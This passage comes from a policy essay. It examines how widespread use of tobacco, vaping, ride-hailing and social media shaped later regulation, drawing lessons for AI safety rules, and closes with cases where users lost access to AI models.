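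Congress then left tobacco out of the main safety laws of the 1970s. The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 and the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 both exclude it by name. When a court found in 1975 that an older law on hazardous household substances could cover cigarettes, Congress amended that law to exclude them too.

Two decades later, these exemptions gave the companies a legal argument. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided that nicotine was a drug and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it, which would bring them under its authority. It sought only to restrict sales and advertising to people under 18, not to ban cigarettes. The companies sued, and in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four.

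The majority reasoned that FDA could allow a drug or device on the market only if it was safe for its intended use. The agency had found that cigarettes were not, so if the law covered them, FDA would have to ban them. But Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965 that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale, so the Court concluded that Congress had never meant FDA to regulate them. Even a mild rule failed because cigarettes had been on sale long enough for Congress to pass those laws, which a company that invented the cigarette in 1996 could not have cited.

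This supports the claim that wide use makes later rules harder to adopt, but the resistance came mainly from tobacco companies and members of Congress from tobacco-growing states, with little from smokers.

The companies also hid what they knew. Through the 1980s they routinely denied that nicotine is addictive, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of internal documents from Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro. A memo from the Tobacco Institute, the companies' trade association, described the claim of addiction as "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have", because a company can't defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker is addicted. In 2006 a federal judge found that the main companies had deceived the public for decades. Deception can delay a rule even if nobody depends on the product, so it is a separate cause of delay from resistance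 by people who do.

The companies have since delayed a rule that would cost smokers almost nothing. In 2009 Congress gave FDA authority over tobacco, including the power to require that pictures of smoking's effects cover half of each side of a pack. About 70% of American adults support such pictures, though support is lower among smokers, according to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*. The companies argued that FDA's first set of warnings violated their freedom of speech, and a court struck it down in 2012. FDA issued eleven new warnings in 2020, and the companies sued again. In 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a further delay, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule*.

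### Growers and the 2004 buyout

From the 1930s the federal government kept tobacco prices high by limiting how much farmers could sell. A quota gave its owner the right to sell a certain number of pounds a year. Owners could rent out their quotas or, within limits, sell them. Farmers who had bought quotas therefore had a sunk investment in the policy. Many other owners had given up farming and collected rent on their quotas.

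By the early 2000s, Americans were smoking less and the companies were buying cheaper leaf abroad, so the government had cut the main quotas by about half since 1997. Growers wanted the government to buy them out. Some health groups were willing to support a buyout if growers accepted FDA regulation, and in July 2004 the Senate passed a bill that combined the two. The House bill contained only the buyout, and the negotiators who merged the bills dropped the FDA's new powers.

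The law that Congress passed in October 2004 ended quotas and price supports. It compensated quota owners and growers with about $10 billion over ten years, funded by a levy on tobacco companies. Owners got $7 a pound and growers got $3, so a farmer who owned and grew a quota of 20,000 pounds received $200,000.

FDA got its authority five years later, in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009. The buyout may have helped, because people who had owned quotas no longer lost income when Americans smoked less. The number of tobacco farms also fell from about 57,000 in 2002 to about 16,000 in 2007, which left fewer growers to object. As a further concession to those who remained, the law keeps FDA inspectors off farms unless the farmer consents.

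However, both senators from North Carolina, the largest tobacco state, voted against the 2009 law. It passed the Senate by 79 votes to 17, so it would probably have passed even with many more growers against it. The Senate had also voted for FDA regulation by a similar margin in 2004, before any grower had been paid. The main obstacles were the House and later President George W. Bush's administration, until elections changed control of both. The buyout probably made the law easier to pass, but it doesn't seem to have been decisive. Congress also gave up the main thing it could have offered growers for supporting regulation when it paid them first.

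Philip Morris, which sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States, backed the 2009 law. Its main rivals opposed the bill and called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act. Limits on advertising make it harder for smaller brands to win customers from the market leader. Philip Morris had also been preparing for regulation for a decade. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence* describes an internal presentation from 1999 that called it "desirable to work with regulators" on unsettled scientific questions, even though the industry was then fighting the FDA in court.

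The law's terms gave Philip Morris further reasons to like it. The law bars the FDA from banning cigarettes or reducing their nicotine to zero. *Compromise or Capitulation?* criticises the law for pre-empting state rules on product standards and labelling. It also objects that the FDA must consider whether a new rule is technically achievable and would create demand for contraband, because companies can challenge the rule in court on either ground. The company's support is therefore weak evidence that a large industry will accept strict rules once the government has compensated its suppliers.

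### Smokers

The history of smokers suggests that using a product every day is not enough to make people defend it. Tens of millions of Americans smoked, and most were addicted, yet they never built a large organisation of their own. The best known smokers' group, the National Smokers Alliance, claimed three million members, but Philip Morris had set it up in 1993 with a public relations firm and paid for it. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* describes how companies use smokers' rights groups as networks they can quickly mobilise against restrictions.

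Philip Morris also looked for allies other than smokers. According to *Hiding in the Shadows*, when Massachusetts proposed making companies disclose cigarette ingredients, Philip Morris polled the public to find out which other industries it could most effectively draw into the dispute. It would have had less need to do this if its millions of loyal customers had been willing to campaign.

Smokers stayed quiet partly because most wish they had never started. Geoffrey Fong and colleagues surveyed smokers in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia for *The near-universal experience of regret among smokers in four countries* (2004). About 90% agreed that they would not have started if they could do it over again.

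Smokers also changed their minds about restrictions after living with them. Ireland banned smoking in workplaces, restaurants and pubs in March 2004, and Fong's group surveyed Irish smokers before and after the ban. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law* reports the same kind of survey in France.

| Smokers who supported a complete ban in | Before the law | About a year later |
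|---|---|---|
| Irish workplaces | 43% | 67% |
| Irish restaurants | 45% | 77% |
| Irish pubs | 13% | 46% |
| French workplaces | 41.5% | 54.3% |

Most Irish smokers still didn't favour a complete ban in pubs, but 83% said the law was a good or very good thing. The researchers also surveyed smokers in the United Kingdom, where no such law yet applied, and found smaller changes. This suggests the law itself changed opinion in Ireland. The French survey has no comparison country. Support among French smokers rose 27 percentage points to 68.5% by the last survey, but support among non-smokers also rose, by about 20 points, so part of the change may have been a general shift in attitudes.

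A survey of Scottish bar workers, *Expectations and changing attitudes of bar workers*, suggests why people came to accept the smoking ban. Among those who smoked, 59% expected the ban to hurt business, but afterwards only 22% thought it had. The share who considered it unfair to smokers fell much less, from 44% to 36%. They had mostly learned that the ban hurt business less than they had feared, which fits Fernandez and Rodrik's argument.

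Smokers therefore caused little of the delay in regulating cigarettes. A ban on smoking at work or in bars affects their daily lives more than a stronger label does. Yet the number of American states with comprehensive smoking bans rose from none in 2000 to 25 in 2010, while stronger labels and FDA oversight took decades. The companies caused most of the delay by concealing evidence and fighting these two measures in Congress and the courts.

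Smokers probably mattered more for the strictest rule, withdrawing cigarettes from sale. No large country has done this, and few politicians have proposed it, so smokers have had nothing to protest against. The surveys can't show how smokers would have reacted, because they cover smoke-free laws, which only limit where people smoke. In the terms used for AI, these laws are limits on behaviour, and the surveys suggest that users' opposition to such limits may fade soon after they take effect.

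### State governments

In 1998, Philip Morris and the three other major tobacco companies settled lawsuits by 46 states over the cost of treating smokers. They agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years, with payments continuing after that. By the early 2000s the payments came to $8 billion a year, according to *Permissive nicotine regulation as a complement to traditional tobacco control*. The payments rise and fall with national cigarette sales, so the settlement gave state governments a financial stake in the industry they had sued.

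That stake affected what the states did in 2003. An Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading people who bought "light" cigarettes, and required a $12 billion bond before the company could appeal. Philip Morris warned that the bond might bankrupt it and that it might miss its next payment to the states. The attorneys general of more than 30 states asked for a smaller bond, and the judge agreed to one. Many states have also passed laws that cap such bonds.

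But the same states raised cigarette taxes and banned smoking in bars, perhaps because of how the settlement divides the money. Each state gets a fixed share of a national total, however much its own residents smoke. If a state with a 2% share adopts a rule that reduces the national total by $50 million, it loses only $1 million, and the other states lose the rest. So each state has little financial reason to oppose its own smoking rules, but all of them lose money if a large company goes bankrupt.

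A national government that taxes cigarettes bears the whole loss of revenue when smoking falls. New Zealand passed a law in 2022 that would have cut the nicotine in cigarettes, stopped most of the shops that sold them from doing so, and banned their sale to anyone born from 2009 onwards. A new government repealed it in 2024, before the main measures took effect. The incoming finance minister had said that the extra tobacco revenue would help to pay for tax cuts. The coalition also argued that the law would create a black market.

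### Snus in Sweden

Snus is a moist tobacco that people hold under the lip. The European Community banned its sale in 1992, when hardly anyone in the member countries used it. About a fifth of men in Sweden used it, and when Sweden joined the European Union in 1995, it obtained an exemption that is still in force.

The same rule therefore passed where few people used snus and failed where many did. This is unusually direct evidence for the counterfactual premise, though Sweden also had a domestic snus manufacturer and a long tradition of use. The Swedes may well have been right to resist, because snus is much less harmful than cigarettes and Sweden now has the lowest rate of daily smoking in the EU.

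### The retreat from a flavour ban in 2019

Many vapers, like Swedish snus users, value their product as a substitute for cigarettes. Some told KFF Health News, in *'We Vape, We Vote'*, that vaping had saved their lives. Vapers were also better placed to organise than smokers. Many went to specialist shops whose owners would lose their business if flavours disappeared, while smokers buy cigarettes in supermarkets and petrol stations, which sell plenty of other things. The United States had more than 10 million adult vapers and about 20,000 vape shop owners. Some of the shops registered voters, and one in Michigan gave a discount on election day to customers who had voted. Olson's theory would predict that the shops did much of the organising, since customers already visited them for another reason.

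On 11 September 2019, President Trump announced a ban on all e-cigarette flavours except tobacco. About five million American teenagers were vaping, and an outbreak of lung disease had frightened the public, although officials later traced it mainly to illicit cannabis products. Vapers protested online and at Trump's public appearances, and a trade group ran television advertisements in which vapers threatened to vote against him. His campaign manager warned him privately that the ban could hurt him in closely divided states. On 4 November, the night before officials planned to announce the final policy, Trump refused to sign it, according to The Day's *Why Trump pulled back from ban on e-cigarette flavors*.

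It is hard to say how many votes were at stake. The Washington Times (2020) reported a poll of nearly 4,700 vapers in 17 states, in which four out of five said a candidate's position on vaping would probably decide their vote. Groups that opposed regulation had commissioned the poll, and people who are angry about a proposal may overstate what they will do a year later. Activists had also claimed credit for Senator Ron Johnson's 2016 re-election in Wisconsin, but their political committee had raised only a little over $3,000, and his opponent's campaign manager saw no evidence that they had swung the result.

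But even a heavily exaggerated threat could worry a candidate. Trump had won Michigan in 2016 by fewer than 11,000 votes. If 300,000 vapers voted there and 4% of them abandoned him over the ban, he would lose 12,000 votes. The voice premise requires only that politicians believe such a threat, and the reporting suggests that Trump did. Fear of job losses also influenced him, and one adviser told reporters that the impeachment hearings had distracted him from deciding (AJC, 2019).

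The administration didn't drop the policy entirely. On 2 January 2020 it restricted flavoured cartridges other than tobacco and menthol, but spared the bottled liquids that vape shops sold (Ebbs, 2020, *Trump administration restricts most flavored vaping cartridges but not menthol*). Advisers who had wanted no crackdown at all lost the argument, according to a New York Times report summarised in KFF Health News' *Trump walks fine line by blocking most vaping flavors*. The rule affected products like those of Juul, the largest company in the business, more than it affected small shops. This suggests that shop owners and their customers had influence of their own, although teenagers' preference for cartridges was also a reason to restrict those first. Two weeks later, Trump told his health secretary that he regretted getting involved, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2020).

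Two earlier attempts to restrict e-cigarettes failed, which weakens the inference that the ban would have passed before vaping became popular. In 2009, when very few Americans vaped, FDA tried to stop imports of e-cigarettes as unapproved drug devices, but sellers sued and won, partly because of the *Brown & Williamson* decision on cigarettes. In 2016 FDA drafted a rule that would have removed flavoured vapes, but officials in President Obama's White House deleted that part. Vapers also lost some fights. *Securing Smokefree Laws Covering Casinos and Bars in Louisiana* describes how they fought to keep e-cigarettes out of New Orleans's 2015 smoking ban, alongside casinos and bars that opposed the whole ban, but the city still banned vaping in casinos and bars.

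Vapers reasonably warned that a flavour ban would send some people back to cigarettes. Abigail Friedman and colleagues later found, in *E-cigarette Flavor Restrictions' Effects on Tobacco Product Sales* (2023), that cigarette sales rose where states and cities restricted flavoured vapes. Vapers were less reliable judges of the harm to teenagers, most of whom had no cigarette habit to give up.

### Menthol and flavour rules in 2026

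The 2009 tobacco law banned cigarettes that tasted of fruit, sweets or cloves, which few people bought. It exempted menthol cigarettes, which made up more than a quarter of sales. This fits the claim that products are harder to restrict once many people use them, though companies also earned far more from menthol than from the other flavours, which may also help explain the exemption.

In 2022, the FDA proposed ending the exemption. Rutgers University researchers analysed all of the nearly 250,000 public comments on this and a related rule on cigars. Rutgers Health's *Tobacco Companies Flooded Federal Comment Process That Stalled Menthol Cigarette Ban* reports that 97% of the comments on menthol were form letters, and that about 46% of those letters contained text traceable to tobacco companies. STAT found that one company emailed a Michigan smoker who supported the ban and urged her to oppose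 it. The companies greatly enlarged the opposition, but 96% of the 3,342 original comments on menthol also opposed the ban, mostly on economic grounds.

The Biden administration postponed its proposed menthol ban in April 2024, citing the volume of comments. An election was approaching, and President Biden needed the support of Black smokers, about 80% of whom used menthols. The Examination's *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments* (2026) reports that some of the civil rights and police groups that lobbied against the ban had received money from the industry. Smokers influenced the outcome mostly as voters whom politicians feared losing, and the companies did much to raise that fear. The Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025. Massachusetts and California have their own restrictions on menthol.

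Vaping policy has also loosened. In May 2026 the FDA authorised fruit-flavoured vapes for the first time, all made by Glas. Perrone (2026) reports in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* that smokers who tried Glas products were much more likely to quit cigarettes completely during a three-month study, but mango and blueberry worked no better than tobacco flavour. The FDA had previously expected flavoured products to show an extra benefit. It excused Glas from this because users must unlock each device, which should make it hard for children to use.

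The same month, FDA issued guidance that lets companies launch some vapes and nicotine pouches before it has finished reviewing them. Some of the officials who would enforce it learned of it only the night before, according to AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026). Large companies seem to have had much more to do with this than vapers did. *Trump Bought Tobacco Stocks and Raked In Industry Donations* (Tahir, 2026) reports that Reynolds American, the maker of Newport cigarettes, gave $5 million to a political fund supporting Trump a week before the guidance appeared. The timing doesn't prove that the donation influenced the guidance. But Marty Makary, who led FDA until that month, has since accused the White House of giving in to industry lobbyists, according to Raw Story's *Ex-Trump health official breaks from admin to go public with corruption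 claims* (2026). The administration has also stepped up enforcement against illicit vapes, which compete with the big companies' products.

Vaping has also created a group that opposes it. Parents, paediatricians and health groups are suing FDA over its e-cigarette enforcement guidance (Law360, *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*). Vaping companies have had more success in court so far. In August 2026 an appeals court overturned FDA decisions that had blocked more than 1.2 million flavoured products (Anderson, 2026, *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*). The court held that FDA had in effect adopted a general rule against flavours without first asking for public comment.

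New vapes are supposed to pass FDA review before they are sold, but many sellers never waited for a decision. On 28 September, the FDA (2026) announced that it intended to replace its review framework, citing the spread of an illicit market and the pace of new products among its reasons. Wide use had made the existing framework harder to enforce, and the agency now treats that difficulty as a reason to replace it.

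## Ride-hailing and social media: when companies call on their users

A company whose product is a phone app can ask millions of customers for help in a single afternoon, while vape shops could register only those who walked in. Several app companies have made such requests. The tactic has defeated some rules, failed against others, and may have helped one pass.

### Growing too popular to ban

Uber's app connects passengers with nearby drivers who use their own cars. When the company started, many large cities required taxis to have a special licence and issued very few of them, so it was unclear whether the service was legal. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Barry and Pollman (2016) call companies like this regulatory entrepreneurs, meaning that their plans rely heavily on getting a law changed. Most companies lobby to protect a business that is already legal, but a regulatory entrepreneur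 starts one that may not be and expects the law to change.

Such a company begins operating where the law is unclear, or breaks it. It then grows as fast as possible, so that by the time officials act, many people would miss the service. Uber sometimes cut its fares so far that it was in effect paying people to ride. When officials act, the company asks its users to object.

Virginia's Department of Motor Vehicles, for example, ordered Uber to stop operating in the state. Uber sent its Virginia users the contact details of the official involved, and within days hundreds wrote to complain. Uber also hired a team of lobbyists. Within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone, and the company got a temporary permit several weeks later.

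Olson's theory predicts that passengers would stay quiet. Suppose losing Uber would cost a passenger $100 a year, and one email has a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving the service. The email is worth a tenth of a cent a year to its sender, which is too little to justify even a minute's work. An app doesn't change this calculation, but it makes objecting so easy that mild annoyance is enough to prompt it. The company does the organising because it has far more at stake than any one passenger.

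Calling on users can help people whom existing rules harm. According to Barry and Pollman, New York increased its taxi licences from about 12,000 to 13,000 in 75 years, while Uber added almost 12,000 cars in four years. Taxi licence owners had been well organised, unlike passengers. But a company will organise its users only where their wishes match its profits, so pedestrians, for example, receive no similar alert.

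### Power without a campaign

Political scientists have usually explained business influence by lobbying and donations, or by politicians' fear that companies will invest elsewhere. Culpepper and Thelen (2019), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, argue that neither fully explains the influence of companies like Google and Facebook, which employ relatively few people and would hardly stop investing in their own platforms because of a regulation. They describe another source, platform power, which comes from consumers' attachment to a service they use every day. Politicians expect these consumers to be angry if a rule disrupts the service.

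Platform power can work without any campaign, because politicians may avoid proposing a rule in the first place. This makes the idea hard to test. If no one proposes a limit on online shopping, the reason may be that politicians fear Amazon's customers or that they see no need for a limit. Culpepper and Thelen acknowledge that the phenomenon is too recent for systematic testing, and they use cases mainly to illustrate the idea.

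Their cases best show when the alliance between a company and its users breaks down. It can break down when users discover that the company's interests conflict with their own. In 2013, for example, Edward Snowden revealed that American intelligence agencies were collecting data through the large internet companies. The European Parliament was already working on a privacy law that had attracted heavy lobbying but little public attention, and the outcry helped strengthen it.

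People may also start to think about an issue as citizens. In Denmark, taxi companies argued that Uber's low prices depended on drivers evading tax. The country's largest union then paid for comic videos about "Poul Uberman", whose mother-in-law in a nursing home showed him what lost taxes would do to public services. The videos got 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people, and Uber lost the political fight.

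To help a company resist regulation, users also need to be able to vote where the rules are made. Airbnb, which arranges short stays in private homes, asked its hosts to resist restrictions in New York, but most of its customers lived elsewhere. Uber's passengers were mostly local, which helps explain why many cities regulated Uber less strictly than Airbnb.

### New York in 2015 and 2018

In July 2015, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, wanted to limit Uber's growth to 1% while the city spent a year studying its effects (Los Angeles Times' *New York City strikes Uber deal* (2015)). Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which showed users a 25-minute wait for a car under the mayor's plan and directed them to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days. Uber also offered free rides to a protest and broadcast advertisements in which drivers said they had struggled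 to pay their mortgages before joining Uber. The campaign cost about $3 million, according to Insurance Journal (2015). On the eve of the council's vote, the city agreed to a four-month study with no limit in the meantime.

Uber's users had a reasonable case at the time. The city's study concluded that ride-hailing apps had mostly replaced yellow taxi trips and did not appear to be causing the extra congestion, according to NY1's *City Hall Releases Report on Impact of For-Hire Vehicles Like Uber* (2016).

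Three years later the council voted 39 to 6 to stop licensing new ride-hailing cars for a year, except wheelchair-accessible ones. It also set minimum pay for drivers. The number of ride-hailing cars had grown from about 15,000 to more than 65,000, according to Gothamist's *New York City Council Passes Year-Long Cap On Uber* (2018). Uber again emailed millions of customers, but its campaign seems to have been less forceful.

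The growth of ride-hailing had created opponents. Taxis and other hired cars now made up 50–75% of the traffic on some of Manhattan's busiest streets. Most app-based drivers earned less than the minimum wage, partly because their cars had no passengers about 45% of the time, so they had a reason to support a limit on new competitors, even though Uber had used drivers' stories against the 2015 limit. Six drivers had taken their own lives in recent months, and the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represented 19,000 drivers, demonstrated regularly outside City Hall. The council's Speaker, Corey Johnson, admitted that blocking the 2015 limit had been a mistake.

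The claim about deployment predicts the opposite order, that the limit would pass when few people used the service and fail once many did. But the delay still had a lasting effect, because the 2018 freeze applied only to new licences and tens of thousands of cars that arrived after 2015 could stay. The earlier limit might have expired after its year, but if the city had kept it, there would have been far fewer cars on the streets. Deployment strengthened the case for a limit, but it also raised the number of cars at which the city could set one.

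*We Break It, You Buy It* (Marxist Sociology, 2022) describes a study of many American cities, which found that those Uber entered later tended to respond more strongly. It attributes this to cities learning from the company's effects elsewhere. In particular, a report had linked assaults on passengers to Uber's refusal to follow local rules on criminal background checks. The finding also fits the claim that deployment creates groups that resist later rules, since a city that Uber entered late could learn from others before its own residents came to depend on the service. The strongest predictors of a tough response were drivers' protests and how strictly the city had regulated in the past.

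### Austin and California

In December 2015 the city council of Austin, Texas, passed a safety rule requiring fingerprint checks for ride-hailing drivers. Uber and its main American rival, Lyft, collected enough signatures to force a public vote on replacing the council's rules with looser ones. They spent more than $8 million, many times what their opponents spent, and warned that they would leave the city if they lost. In May 2016 Austin's voters rejected the proposal by 56% to 44%.

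Both companies left within days. Smaller services that accepted fingerprinting, including a local non-profit, soon replaced them, so Austin's residents depended on ride-hailing much more than on Uber. In threatening to leave, the companies had also exaggerated the difficulty of complying, because Uber's drivers in New York already gave fingerprints. Uber often adapts its service to local rules while continuing to challenge them, according to *The politics of Uber* (Valdez, 2022), which compares New York, Madrid and Berlin.

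The companies then turned to the state government. In May 2017 Texas passed a law that replaced city rules on ride-hailing with statewide ones and didn't require fingerprints, and Uber and Lyft returned to Austin. Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018), in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, find a broader pattern in which Uber first disregarded the rules for taxis and then obtained separate rules for itself. Austin's users did not decide the outcome. Most people who voted in the city had rejected the companies' position, and the companies overcame that vote through ordinary lobbying of the state.

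California's dispute is a less direct comparison with AI safety because it concerned drivers' employment rights. Although ride-hailing was already in wide use, the state passed a law in 2019 that made it much harder for companies to treat workers as independent contractors. Uber, Lyft and several delivery companies then spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, a ballot measure to exempt their drivers, which was about ten times what their opponents spent.

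The apps showed passengers and drivers messages supporting Proposition 22. In August 2020 a judge had ordered Uber and Lyft to treat their drivers as employees, and both prepared to suspend service in California until an appeals court gave them more time. Voters therefore had recent reason to think they might lose the service. In November they approved the measure by about 59% to 41%.

We can't tell from California's vote how much users' attachment affected the result, because the companies advertised so heavily. Austin's vote shows that greatly outspending the other side isn't always enough to win. California's measure also gave drivers some new benefits, including guaranteed minimum earnings while carrying passengers, so voters could support it without feeling that they had put cheap rides ahead of drivers.

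Proposition 22 will be hard to undo, even if users' enthusiasm fades. The companies used their successful ballot vote to protect themselves against later votes in the legislature, which can amend the measure only with a seven-eighths majority in each house. California's Supreme Court upheld it in 2024.

### TikTok's appeal to Congress

In early 2024 Congress considered a bill that would bar app stores from offering TikTok, a video app with about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the American business. On 7 March the app showed users a message warning of a "total shutdown" and asked for their postcodes so it could connect them to their representatives. So many people called that some offices turned off their phones. Many callers were children, and a few threatened to harm themselves.

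That afternoon a House committee approved the bill 50 to 0, and six days later the full House passed it 352 to 65. The bill's supporters had argued that a company under Chinese influence could use TikTok to manipulate Americans. They could now point to children calling Congress because the app had told them to. One sponsor, Raja Krishnamoorthi, later suggested that the calls had turned hesitant supporters into firm ones. He had an interest in saying so, and committee members had also received a classified briefing that day, so the bill might have won as many votes without the calls.

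President Biden signed a version of the bill in April 2024, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in January 2025. TikTok went offline for less than a day. Donald Trump, who had tried to ban the app during his first term, promised to delay enforcement and then did so repeatedly for a year. In January 2026 TikTok's American business passed to a joint venture owned mostly by investors including the software company Oracle. ByteDance kept just under 20% and licenses its recommendation algorithm to the venture, so some critics questioned whether it had given up control.

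TikTok's users may have had their influence after the law passed. Trump credited TikTok with helping him among young voters, though a major Republican donor also had a large stake in ByteDance. Support for a ban among American adults had also fallen, from 50% in March 2023 to 32% in the summer of 2024, according to the Pew Research Center. Barry and Pollman had pointed out that a regulatory entrepreneur gains as much from a reliable promise not to enforce a law as from its repeal. TikTok got a year of non-enforcement without Congress repealing the law.

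### Users who would prefer a world without the product

Many daily TikTok users might have been happier if nobody could use it. Economists usually measure the value of a free product by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give it up. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, argue that this measure is misleading when a product also makes life worse for people who don't use it. A student without Instagram, for example, may feel excluded because everyone else has it.

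The researchers tested this with real money on more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked the usual question of how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They then explained that they planned to recruit many students at the same university to deactivate together, and asked how much the student would need if the others deactivated too. Finally, they asked whether the student would prefer that all participants, themselves included, deactivate. Students who preferred this could say how much they would pay for it, and the rest could say how much compensation they would need.

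| Average answer | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users needed to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| What users would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |
| What non-users would pay for everyone else to leave | $67 | $39 |

TikTok and Instagram both look valuable by the standard measure, but 64% of TikTok's active users and 48% of Instagram's would have been better off if the product did not exist. The version published in the American Economic Review in 2025 reaches the same overall conclusion, that the benefit to users is positive by the standard measure and negative once the effect on non-users is included.

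The two answers are consistent. A student with the average answers for TikTok would be $59 worse off than now if they quit alone and $28 better off if everyone quit. For this student, being the only person without TikTok is therefore $87 worse than nobody having it. The student keeps using TikTok mainly to avoid being the only one without it, and fear of missing out was one of the main reasons that students gave.

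How attached users seem to be therefore depends on what they are asked. If a pollster asks whether they would mind losing their accounts, most will imagine being the only one to leave. A ban makes everybody leave, so it is closer to the researchers' final question. The people who respond to an app's call for help are also likely to be its keenest users. The 20,000 emails in New York and the calls to Congress show that some users cared a great deal, but they are weak evidence of how the millions who ignored the message felt.

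The experiment is a limited guide to politics. College students are more likely than most people to have all their friends on one app, and they were considering four weeks without it, not a permanent ban. A law banning only TikTok would leave Instagram available, so their friends might move there.

AI probably resembles this trap less than social media does. Someone who uses a chatbot to understand a medical letter benefits whether or not their friends use one. The closest equivalent is AI that people use mainly to keep up with others. If job applicants let AI write their cover letters only because other applicants do, most might prefer that none of them did. Before anyone treats heavy use as opposition to a rule, a survey could distinguish these cases by asking users how much they would need to be paid to stop using AI while others continued, and then how they would feel if everyone stopped.

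### Australia's ban for under-16s

In November 2024 Australia's parliament passed a law that requires large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. It took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms that don't comply face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but children and parents face no penalty. A YouGov poll shortly before the vote found that 77% of Australians supported the ban.

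The ban was one of the strictest rules any democracy had imposed on social media, even though Australian children had been using it for well over a decade. The children who would lose access could not vote. Their parents could, and many wanted the ban because of the effects of widespread use, so they formed a constituency against the companies. Adults could keep their own accounts, which left the companies few voting users to call on. Appeals to users had already failed to stop an Australian law requiring platforms to negotiate payment for news. Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California* mentions that Google used its services to lobby Australians against that law. Parliament passed it in 2021 after making some concessions.

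Children have mostly resisted the ban by ignoring it. Platforms removed about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks, but surveys of children aged 10 to 15 by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, found that the share with an account on a restricted platform fell only from 52.4% just before or around the start of the ban to 42.1% in March and April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026). In the later survey, 81.5% of the children had used one of the platforms in the previous four weeks.

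An independent study of 408 adolescents, published in the British Medical Journal, found much the same. Three months after the ban began, more than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that 15–19% of the adolescents used a fake account, and 9–29% used somebody else's. About two-thirds had encountered an age check, but they often only had to state their age or submit a photo. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and didn't change among 12- and 13-year-olds.

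Bursztyn and colleagues' results suggest why weak enforcement is a particular problem here. A child who obeys the ban while most friends ignore it is like a student who deactivates alone. The ban was supposed to spare children that choice by removing everyone together. If it removes only a few, they face the disadvantages of leaving without the benefit of their peers having left too, so they have good reason to return.

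The government has so far continued to support the ban despite this evasion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese acknowledged in June 2026 that the ban was too easy to avoid, according to South China Morning Post's *Australia PM* (2026). After eSafety published its findings, the government defended the ban by comparing it to minimum drinking ages, which many teenagers also break (iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026)). Legal challenges were due for hearing in November. Britain, France and several other countries have moved towards similar laws, apparently undeterred by the poor early results.

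### When calling on users works

According to Barry and Pollman, a company that wants to mobilise its users must be able to add them quickly, contact them often and appeal to a wide range of people. It also helps to know where users live, so that each complaint reaches the right politician, and to have some affluent users, because American policy responds more to people with high incomes. Chatbot developers meet most of these conditions, and some of their users have already protested when a company changed or withdrew a model.

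How much users can help a company also depends on which institution makes the decision. Uber did best against city and state politicians. Napster, which let people share music files, had a large and growing user base but lost in federal court, where popularity was no defence to copyright claims. In India, Facebook spent $45 million promoting a free but limited internet service and urged its users to write to the telecoms regulator. The regulator complained that Facebook was turning a consultation into an "orchestrated opinion poll", and ruled against it in 2016. On this evidence, users' complaints would do less to stop an AI rule if an independent agency applied it under existing powers. Users could still persuade elected politicians to withhold or remove those powers.

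Organised opponents made a large difference where the company had many users. Denmark's unions and New York's drivers could describe a specific harm and say who suffered it. In New York's 2015 dispute, the mayor relied on a traffic forecast that the city's own study later failed to confirm. An AI rule based on harm to identifiable people should therefore withstand a users' campaign better than one based on a prediction, even if the predicted harm is far worse.

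A company must also persuade its users that the rule will take something from them. This is easiest when the rule would withdraw a service they already use, but Uber managed it without that in 2015. New York's proposed limit would not have removed any cars, yet Uber convinced thousands of people that they would wait 25 minutes for one. An AI developer could use the same method against a limit on training, even though every current model would keep running. It might add a button that shows users a slower or less capable chatbot and ask them to complain to their representatives.

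## AI users: what happened when access was cut or changed

Smokers and Uber passengers are only a rough guide to how AI users would respond to a safety rule. Cases where people suddenly lost access to an AI system, or found that it had changed, provide closer evidence. These cases give some idea of how much users lost, whether they protested and whether anyone gave way, so they bear on the stake, the cost and the voice, but they can't settle the counterfactual.

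| What users lost | Who acted | Time in use | What remained | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erotic role-play in Replika, February 2023 | The company, under pressure from a regulator | Years, for some users | The same app without the feature | Existing users got it back the next month |
| ChatGPT in Italy, April 2023 | A privacy regulator | Four months | Other AI tools | Access returned after four weeks |
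| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | OpenAI | 15 months | GPT-5 | Paying users got it back within days |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | OpenAI | 21 months | Newer models | The retirement went ahead |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | The US government | Three days | Anthropic's other models and its rivals' | Access returned after 19 days |

A company that gives in to angry customers may only be protecting its revenue, so the two GPT-4o cases are better evidence of how attached users were than of how much influence they would have over lawmakers.

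### Italy's block of ChatGPT

In early April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting the personal data it used to train its models. Some Italian programmers complained online that they had lost an essential part of their working day.

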